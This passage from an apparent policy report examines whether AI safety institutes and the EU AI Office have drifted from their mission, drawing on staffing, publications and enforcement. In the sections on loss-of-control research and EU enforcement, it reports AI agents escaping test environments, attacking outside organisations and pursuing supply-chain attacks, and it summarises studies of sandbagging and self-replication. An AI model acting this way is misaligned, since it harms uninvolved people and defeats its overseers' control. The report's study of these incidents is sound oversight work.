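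The directors who signed the November letter are also consistent with continuity. One of them, Henry de Zoete, advised Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023, when Sunak's government founded the institute.

### Borrowed staff in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France

Elsewhere, much of the work depends on secondments, in which staff are on loan from other organisations. This complicates the evidence. Secondments can change a body's direction without any job advert, and people on loan usually expect to go back, which gives their home organisation some influence over what they do.

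South Korea's institute is the clearest case, since all eight of its first staff were on loan from its host, ETRI. As it grows, it will be useful to track how many of the 30 or so planned posts are permanent and who lends staff for the rest. If companies from the surrounding consortium began lending the people who test models, the institute would depend more on industry, even if its headcount and remit stayed the same. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University.

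In Japan, the indicator is which teams new staff join as the secretariat roughly doubles from about 30 people. Japan will have gone some way toward building a testing institute if most join the evaluation and research team, but the balance will have shifted toward competitiveness if most run trials with companies. The first executive director, Akiko Murakami, had been a researcher at IBM and then chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan, so the institute had industry experience from the beginning.

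Singapore's institute probably advertises its vacancies among Nanyang Technological University's research posts, so a search for "AI safety institute" may miss them. Universities employ many researchers on fixed-term contracts, so a run of departures there is less alarming than it would be in a ministry. The institute's head, Lam Kwok-Yan, is a computer science professor who specialises in security.

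Two of these three leaders came from computer security. Even if their institutes do a lot of security work in 2026, the directors' backgrounds are not evidence of a shift, because they were the same at the start.

For France's INESIA, an observer has to code the job adverts of its four member bodies and keep only the posts that involve evaluating AI. Without that filter, a recruitment drive for ordinary cybersecurity at ANSSI would look like a French shift toward security. The same filter is needed for India's institute, which has a hub-and-spoke structure.

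### The EU AI Office: too few people, or different work?

The EU AI Office took about two years to reach the staffing level planned for its launch. In May 2024 the European Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Around December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, only 30 of them working on the AI Act. By mid-2025 there were more than 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is about 65 per cent more than Voss's count, but comparing it with the original plan would show no growth.

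Recruitment plans are no better a guide. In September 2025 the office planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, Transformer reported. About two months later it planned to hire 53 more to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The plans may overlap, but together they suggest up to 88 new hires, while the published staff totals rose only from "more than 125" to "more than 140".

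The dispute is mainly about the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models. It had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier put the number at over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The difference could come from departures or a different way of counting, so the two figures are not enough to conclude that the unit shrank.

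The regulation and compliance unit brings the total to 71. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions across the two units during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 more people who will begin monitoring companies. These are probably the same posts. If so, adding them together or counting them as 2026 staff would be a mistake.

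Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the safety unit's staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would require a net gain of 31 people a year for four years. If the unit received all 40 of the new posts and another 40 each year, it would reach 160 early in 2030. If it received half as many, it would get there around 2033. In 2025, Voss had asked for more than 200 people to implement the Act, nearly three times the 71 in place a year later.

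In a second open letter, from November 2026, three AI policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) told EU leaders more specifically why the numbers matter, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups argue that the most demanding rules rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs people who can verify claims about computing power and test results. Lawyers can check whether a company has filed its documents, but rerunning its evaluations takes engineers, whom the office finds hard to recruit.

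Pay is part of the reason. Transformer found that recent adverts for the office offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax. One British advert offered £85,000 to £135,000, or roughly $115,000 to $180,000, and AI companies can pay many times more than either. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The office's hiring process also takes months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the British institute for the EU's safety unit, and at least two people went the other way in 2025. They continued to do similar work, so these moves shift capacity between the two bodies but are weak evidence about the mission of either.

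Leadership posts also stayed empty for a long time. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its set-up. Both posts were still vacant in September 2025. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024, but Politis reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, only around the start of enforcement in 2026. Abate researches how to prove mathematically that automated systems behave as intended, a specialism very close to the office's safety tasks.

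All of this is strong evidence of weak capacity, but not, by itself, of a changed mission. An office that had moved on to industrial policy would be adding people elsewhere and letting the safety posts lapse, and the figures suggest the opposite. In Voss's 2024 count, 35 per cent of staff (30 of 85) worked on the AI Act. In 2026 the safety and compliance units had about half the staff (71 of roughly 140), and they account for about three-quarters of the office's net growth. The comparison is imperfect, since Voss was campaigning for more staff and may have counted narrowly. But the share could have fallen only if the true 2024 number was above 43, rather than 30.

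However, understaffing can also be deliberate, since a government that wants a regulator to do less can leave it short of people. *The New York Times* reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss, from the same party as the Commission's president, called enforcement "not on the level" it should be.

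Comparing the posts the Commission funds with the posts it fills helps distinguish a shortage of recruits from a decision not to hire. If the Commission funds posts for safety engineers but the office can't fill them, that points to a shortage. The slow hiring process and low pay suggest that a shortage explains a good part of the record so far. If the roughly 40 posts for 2027 disappear from the budget, or go to units that promote AI, the case that the office's mission has drifted becomes much stronger.

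## What do published evaluations and research show?

A body can hire people for a subject and then publish nothing about it for years. A finished evaluation or paper is a credible sign of its priorities, because specialists spent months on it. It also gives far more detail than a budget line or a job advert. But outsiders see only what the body chooses to release.

### How to build a record of output

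1. List every report, paper, evaluation, software release and round of grants, with its date. Check more than one source. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a blog and a separate page of research papers, and the blog omits a large experiment on persuasion from June 2026.
2. Count each piece of work once, even if it appears as a paper, a blog post and a press release. Credit joint work to the bodies that led it.
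3. Write the coding rules before starting, and code what the researchers measured rather than why they measured it. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in people's political attitudes and donations to charity. Their introduction mentions disinformation, scams and AI systems that might win over their own human auditors. A coder who relied on it could file the paper under societal harms, crime or loss of control. Going by what they measured, it belongs under societal harms.
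4. Have a second person code a random sample independently, as with job adverts. Some agreement will be luck, which Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for:

   κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 16 of 20 items and would have agreed on 5 by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.73. A κ below about 0.6 usually means that the coding rules are too vague. Large programmes should count for more than blog posts. For example, a partnership announcement might count as 1, a paper or model evaluation as 3, and a programme lasting a year or more as 10. These weights are arbitrary, so other weights should be tried to see whether the conclusion still holds. The results should include the number of items on each subject as well as its share of the total.

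### Why the record can mislead

Publications lag behind the decisions that led to them. Researchers collected the data for AISI's best-known study of persuasion between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the study on 4 December, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. The experiments therefore began ten weeks before ministers renamed the institute, but a coder who used the journal's date would treat them as the renamed institute's choice. The dates of data collection are a better guide when a paper gives them. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that much of what a body publishes in the year after a change reflects earlier decisions.

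Governments also keep a lot of testing to themselves. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then. For nearly two years, for example, the institute's blog had no post devoted to chemistry or biology, although staff were running laboratory studies and testing models against scientists with PhDs during that time. Two such posts then appeared on the same day in October 2026. A coder should therefore record a gap in publication as "unknown" rather than as zero.

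Finally, a body can devote more of its output to a subject because the risk has grown. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute measured some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The following month, it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks on computer networks. Because the institute was founded to minimise surprise, it ought to publish more about cyber after results like these.

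To distinguish a growing risk from a political shift, an observer can look at researchers who do not answer to the same ministers. If universities, AI companies and foreign institutes all publish more about cyber at the same time, British politics is unlikely to be the main cause. The observer can also check what happened to research on other subjects. A minister who wants more security work may cut research on societal harms to fund it, whereas a growing cyber risk is no reason to cut that research unless staff are short.

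### The British record before and after February 2025

The AI Security Institute lists 97 blog posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The table assigns each post one subject, based on its title and summary line. Some posts have no date, but their position in the list shows whether they came before or after the institute was renamed on 14 February 2025.

| Subject | Before the renaming (12 months) | After the renaming (20 months) |
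|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Biological and chemical risk | 1 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 7 |
| Safeguards against misuse in general | 1 | 6 |
| Standards | 0 | 1 |
| Adoption | 0 | 1 |
| Several risks at once | 7 | 5 |
| Methods and tools | 4 | 11 |
| Partnerships and news | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The institute published more in almost every category. Posts on societal harms rose from about two a year to four, and posts on loss of control rose from about two a year to eleven. Research papers also appeared faster. AISI's separate page for them lists 6 dated entries from the four months before the renaming and 43 from the sixteen months after it.

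Shares are much less reliable here, because only seven posts on a single subject came before the renaming, and one more or less would have changed the percentages considerably. Among single-subject posts, societal harms fell from 29 per cent (2 of 7) to 15 per cent (7 of 47), while loss of control rose from 29 to 38 per cent.

The result also depends on how much weight each post gets. Two of the largest programmes since the renaming are the *Science* persuasion study and the alignment grants. If each counts as ten posts, societal harms make up 25 per cent of the later total, close to their earlier share, and loss of control makes up 42 per cent. The claim that societal research declined relative to other subjects therefore depends heavily on giving an experiment with tens of thousands of participants the same weight as a short blog post.

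The evidence for growth in loss-of-control work is stronger, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Many early posts covered several risks, such as those on the British and American institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all such posts counted as loss of control in both periods, the rate would have risen from about 9 a year to about 14, an increase of roughly half rather than more than fivefold.

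Only one of the 72 posts is about adoption. It describes a February 2026 pilot study that the institute ran alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit to measure how much AI raises productivity in common work tasks. This is very little evidence of a shift toward competitiveness, but it is worth recording in case more such posts follow.

### Did societal research shrink?

Societal research continued after the renaming, mostly under new labels. The institute called this work "societal impacts" in 2024, and the 2025 agenda divided it into human influence and societal resilience. The AI Security Institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, but it was not entirely new, since the institute had invited applications for grants on "systemic AI safety" in October 2024. As part of the societal resilience work, staff planned to track problems such as overreliance on AI,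 labour market disruption and critical infrastructure failures.

The subject matter did change somewhat. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits its societal chapter to effects closely tied to what AI can do, and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental effects. The chapter covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. It has no results on bias, which ministers had told the institute to drop.

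None of the 97 titles and summary lines mentions bias either, but the institute did run early bias tests. It described them in a February 2024 post whose summary line says only that it covers the general approach to evaluations. A search of titles and summary lines would therefore have missed the work even while it was going on, so anyone trying to date the end of a small line of research has to read the full texts.

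#### The persuasion study

The biggest piece of societal research was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues from a set of 707. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to moral values or presenting facts. They compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

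The main aim was to find out what makes AI more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
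| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Personalising messages, which had caused much public concern, made little difference to how persuasive they were. Further training after a model's initial training affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. The researchers made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by choosing among its draft replies, a technique that people without much computing power could also use.

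Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models made 466,769 claims that could be checked, and 81 per cent were rated accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones.

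A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on participants' opinions remained. The main limitation is that the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot.

Because this study began before the renaming, the 2026 experiments are better evidence that the institute still wanted to do such research. They used models including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so at least some of the work took place about a year or more after the renaming. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared.

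Other societal research also continued. In one AISI survey, 33 per cent of 2,028 British participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. In another, of nearly 2,500 voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In the institute's trials, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. These studies cover manipulation, misinformation and users' wellbeing, which were all part of the founding remit. The published record therefore supports the conclusion that the institute narrowed its work by dropping bias, but not that it retreated from societal harms in general.

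### Did work on loss of control grow?

Some loss-of-control research that appeared soon after the renaming must have started before it. In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of its tasks, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The tasks were simplified, and the models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves onto.

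AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging without being told to, though the search could have missed models that hid their intentions.

By 2026 the institute's work had moved from AI systems' capabilities to their behaviour. Between late July and late September, it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it explained why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that others rely on. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. The three posts reporting this make up a sixth of the institute's loss-of-control posts since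 the renaming, and they arose from an incident it had not planned.

The disclosure is itself useful evidence, because it required the institute to admit that its testing had put outsiders at risk. A body concerned mainly with its reputation would have been tempted to withhold it.

Grants are a better guide to planned priorities. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended, announced its first 60 projects and said that new partners had raised its funding to £27 million, from £15 million at launch. The systemic safety programme, which covers societal risks, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each in April 2025, for a total of at most £4 million. The Alignment Project therefore attracted at least 6.7 times as much money.

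That ratio probably overstates the institute's own preference, because outside partners supplied part of the £27 million. Still, staff had to set up the programme, recruit the partners and select the projects after ministers had put crime and national security first. Together with the rise in posts, this is good evidence that work on loss of control grew. At the end of 2025, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year (Beaumont, 2025). "Accelerated" fits the record better than "sharpened", because the institute also added new subjects.

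### Cyber: a security shift, or a growing risk?

Institute staff tested cyber capabilities throughout its first year with "Security" in its name, and had built more than 80 automated tests by May 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* included combined cyber results that December, but did not identify any model or company. All nine cyber posts on the institute's blog came after 19 February 2026, so someone who read only the blog could conclude that the institute had little interest in cyber during that first year.

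AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, directly compares open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer. After releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers can use the same capabilities freely.

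The researchers used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. On these tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

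The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another model released seven months before it. AISI estimated the gap from both tests at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

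The narrowing is plausible, but the 2025 figures came from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check them in the same detail. The institute did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jumps of April 2026, and open models might take longer to match those. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the American institute, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well behind the best closed models.

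The move toward naming models matters as much as the results for judging the institute's mission. In May 2024 AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published tests, which covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The institute did not name the models in those results. It named two in late 2024, returned to anonymous results in the *Trends Report*, and named many in 2026. Publishing named results is riskier for a body that depends on companies for access, because a company can object to them.

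The rise in cyber publications is weak evidence of a shift toward security. The institute had tested cyber capabilities from the beginning, the risk grew quickly, and work on societal harms and loss of control continued. Three posts on fraud, child sexual abuse material and the future of crime are better evidence, because the institute had published nothing on crime before ministers created the criminal misuse team.

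### What the other bodies published

The Japanese institute's main early publications were guides for tests run by others. In September 2024 it published one on what to evaluate and another on red teaming. The first sets out ten areas to check, including fairness, misinformation, privacy and security. Neither guide evaluates a named model. This fits Japan's original plan to rely partly on tests that others developed, so the lack of model results in 2024 is part of the baseline for judging later changes. Published results for named models would show that the institute had built the testing capacity it planned.

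In December 2025, South Korea's science ministry published the results of a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The country's safety institute carried out the evaluation with a telecommunications standards association. The ministry reported that Kanana was safer than comparable models from Meta and Mistral.

This is clearly safety testing, but it also gives a Korean company something to advertise. Helping domestic companies compete was among the institute's aims from the start, so one favourable result is not evidence of drift. It would be more worrying if the institute later tested many Korean models and published only the favourable results. An observer should record which models the institute tests, who asked for the tests and whether any models fail.

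In Singapore, much of the published testing comes from the media and technology regulator rather than the institute. In February 2025, the month Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit, the regulator published the results of a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in AI. It named the models involved as Claude, Llama, Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The exercise shows that the Singaporean government cared about bias, but crediting it to the institute would exaggerate the institute's output.

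Singapore also hosted a conference of more than 100 participants that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May 2025. The document divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It lists research priorities and reports no test results, and because many of its contributors were foreign, it is a poor guide to what Singapore's own researchers do. Papers from the Digital Trust Centre, coded by the same rules as the British papers, would be better evidence.

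French publications are also hard to attribute. A week after the government founded INESIA, one of its members, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, published a paper with foreign partners on managing cyber risks from AI. ANSSI must have started work on it before INESIA existed. Like the British research agenda, INESIA's programme for 2026 and 2027 is a statement of plans that readers can compare with later results. It is sensible to count a member's publication as INESIA's work only if it credits INESIA or reports work from the programme.

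India's institute is even harder to assess. The IndiaAI Mission chose its first group of responsible AI projects in October 2024, before the institute was announced, so those projects, on subjects such as bias and making models forget data, are part of the baseline. Results from the institute's member institutions would show whether it has since given them any common direction.

The EU AI Office's best-known technical work is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts drafted it with the Office's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter lists four risks in particular for developers of the most advanced models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The Commission also published guidelines on which models the law covers and a template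 for describing training data.

These documents explain what companies should test and disclose, but contain no results for named models. The lack of results is less surprising for a regulator than for a research institute. The code also shows that the office still prioritized at least one societal harm, manipulation, alongside weapons and loss of control.

### Joint tests by the international network

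The network's exercises let the smaller bodies take part in testing they might not manage alone. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result.

The next exercise, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Swahili. The network published the results in June 2025. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Testers also found that AI grading of the answers was unreliable without human checks, which matters to any government that wants to use English-language tests on models its citizens use in another language.

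In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The public account focused on how to run such tests rather than on how the models scored. The network was already working on measurement five months before it took a name that described this work, so the renaming followed a change in its activities.

Joint exercises can inflate a country's record. If all ten members took credit for all three exercises, a simple count would show 30 evaluations instead of three. Taking part is still some evidence of activity, especially for bodies that publish little else, but it is better evidence of a body's priorities if the body chose the subject, supplied the test or ran it in its own language.

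## What do enforcement actions show, and what replaces them where a body has no powers?

While published tests show what a body's staff study, enforcement shows whether the body will act on its findings when a company would prefer that it didn't. Of the seven bodies, only the EU AI Office can enforce rules itself. South Korea has a safety law, but a ministry enforces it rather than the safety body. The other bodies depend on persuasion, so observers have to look for signs that companies and regulators listen to them.

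### The enforcement ladder

Regulators tend to start gently and get tougher if a company doesn't cooperate. For the EU AI Office, the steps are roughly these:

| Step | What the regulator does | Main cost to the regulator | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains what the law requires | Staff time | Yes |
| Informal contact | Talks to companies and accepts voluntary documents | Very little | Rarely |
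| Request for information | Uses a legal power to demand answers | Experts to check the replies | Sometimes |
| Evaluation | Tests a model, or hires experts to test it | Scarce engineers and computing power | Often only afterwards |
| Investigation | Opens formal proceedings over a suspected breach | Months of work, and embarrassment if the case fails | Usually |
| Market restriction | Orders a company to limit or withdraw a model | Court challenges and angry users | Yes |
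| Fine | Makes the company pay | Court challenges and political retaliation | Yes |

A regulator can skip enforcement steps, or evaluate a model in the middle of an investigation, but the higher steps generally take more work and carry more risk. Requests and evaluations mostly use up specialists' time, often weeks that they can't spend on other work. A formal investigation also puts pressure on the regulator to produce a result, because closing the case with nothing to show would be a visible failure. A fine can be challenged in court, where judges might narrow the regulator's powers for years. An office that had quietly become an industry promoter would have little reason to take these risks, so escalation is good evidence that a regulator still takes enforcement seriously.

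A lack of enforcement action is much harder to interpret. The regulator may have lost interest, but it may also be short of staff, working in secret or dealing with companies that comply. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave another reason in August 2026, when she said the Commission had not sent formal requests to every AI developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

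Large cases are also slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The lack of any AI Act fine four months after the Office gained its powers is therefore almost no evidence about whether its mission has changed.

### The EU from August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents AI companies in the EU, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

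The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use of their models after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can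 issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Counting companies alone would make the Office look mainly like a copyright enforcer, so an observer should also record the subject and depth of each request.

The safety questions followed two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), 40 experts concluded that the OpenAI incident had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it in a real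 system. They saw the immediate lesson as people having overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is a clear escalation, since the Office had the easier option of relying on what the companies volunteered.

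The questions became more specific in the autumn. The independent scientists on the AI Act's Scientific Panel contributed some of them after meeting Virkkunen on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The October and November reports describe overlapping questions, so they may refer to the same round.

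On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

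That statement corrects news reports from October, which had already described the Commission as "investigating" both companies. In December it was still at the third step of the ladder. It is safer to code the legal act than the wording of a headline. Someone who coded the October headlines as an investigation would have placed the Office too high, and would then have missed the real move up if formal proceedings followed.

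The record so far is strong evidence that the Office is still enforcing. The copyright requests are especially useful evidence because they had nothing to do with the hacks, which were so prominent that even a reluctant regulator might have had to send letters. The requests went to companies that had not published the required information about their training data or had ignored informal questions, which suggests that the Office was preparing to use its powers even without the hacks. It also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside testers should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These are sensible preparations for the fourth step, but it is uncertain whether the Office can take it with only 36 people in its safety unit.

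### Does the law cover a test that went wrong?

The planned investigations may run into a legal problem because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act did not apply, regardless of how much damage the models did.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also reply that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting.

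None of these replies is decisive. Lawyers for the companies could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that nobody intended to test anything on Hugging Face's servers. The first argument is strongest if the company never released the model, and weaker if customers in the EU were already using it.

Because of this dispute, what it would mean for the Commission to drop the cases depends on why it did so. If its lawyers expected to lose, that would reveal a gap in the Act, and the Commission could show it was still committed to its mission by asking legislators to close the gap. Dropping the cases without a legal explanation, or after American pressure, would be much stronger evidence of retreat. Going ahead despite the risk of losing in court would be stronger evidence of commitment than pursuing an easy case.

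### Delays elsewhere in the AI Act

The claim that the EU is retreating rests mainly on the delay to its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to score exams, sort job applications and decide who gets credit. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Office's enforcement powers, but the EU's amending law postponed them. One of the duties requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk gives the new starting date for this duty as 2 December 2027, 16 months later.

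The same law also added a ninth ban, which applies from December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the eight practices that the EU banned from February 2025, such as social scoring.

The delay is a concession to companies, and people rejected by an unfair hiring system in 2027 will have less protection than the EU promised. But it is weak evidence about the AI Office, because national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The rules the Office enforces for general-purpose models took effect on time, and the Office used its new powers within a month. Critics are right that the EU has weakened its timetable, but the record contradicts the stronger claim that the Office has given up on enforcement.

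The delay could still narrow the Office's work in practice. The postponed rules deal largely with societal harms such as discrimination, while the Office's safety questions have mostly been about security and loss of control. For now, its staff are still preparing for the postponed duties. They have drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessments, which is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. The Scientific Panel is also planning work on harmful manipulation and other social risks. A second delay in 2027 would be more worrying, especially if the Commission also reassigned the staff doing this work.

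### South Korea: duties now, fines later

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply only to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the government set by decree. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

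Other duties apply to many more companies. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must plan how to manage risk and arrange for human oversight.

The science ministry enforces all of this. It can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or very roughly €18,000. The ministry can fine a developer for skipping the risk assessment only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the violation. For a large AI company, the order and the publicity around it would matter much more than the fine.

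Before the Act took effect, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year without fines, during which it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. An absence of fines in 2026 is therefore not evidence of whether the ministry is committed to enforcement. Its choices after January 2027 will be more informative. Extending the grace period once might be reasonable if companies were confused about the rules, but repeated extensions would suggest that the ministry was putting competitiveness ahead of safety.

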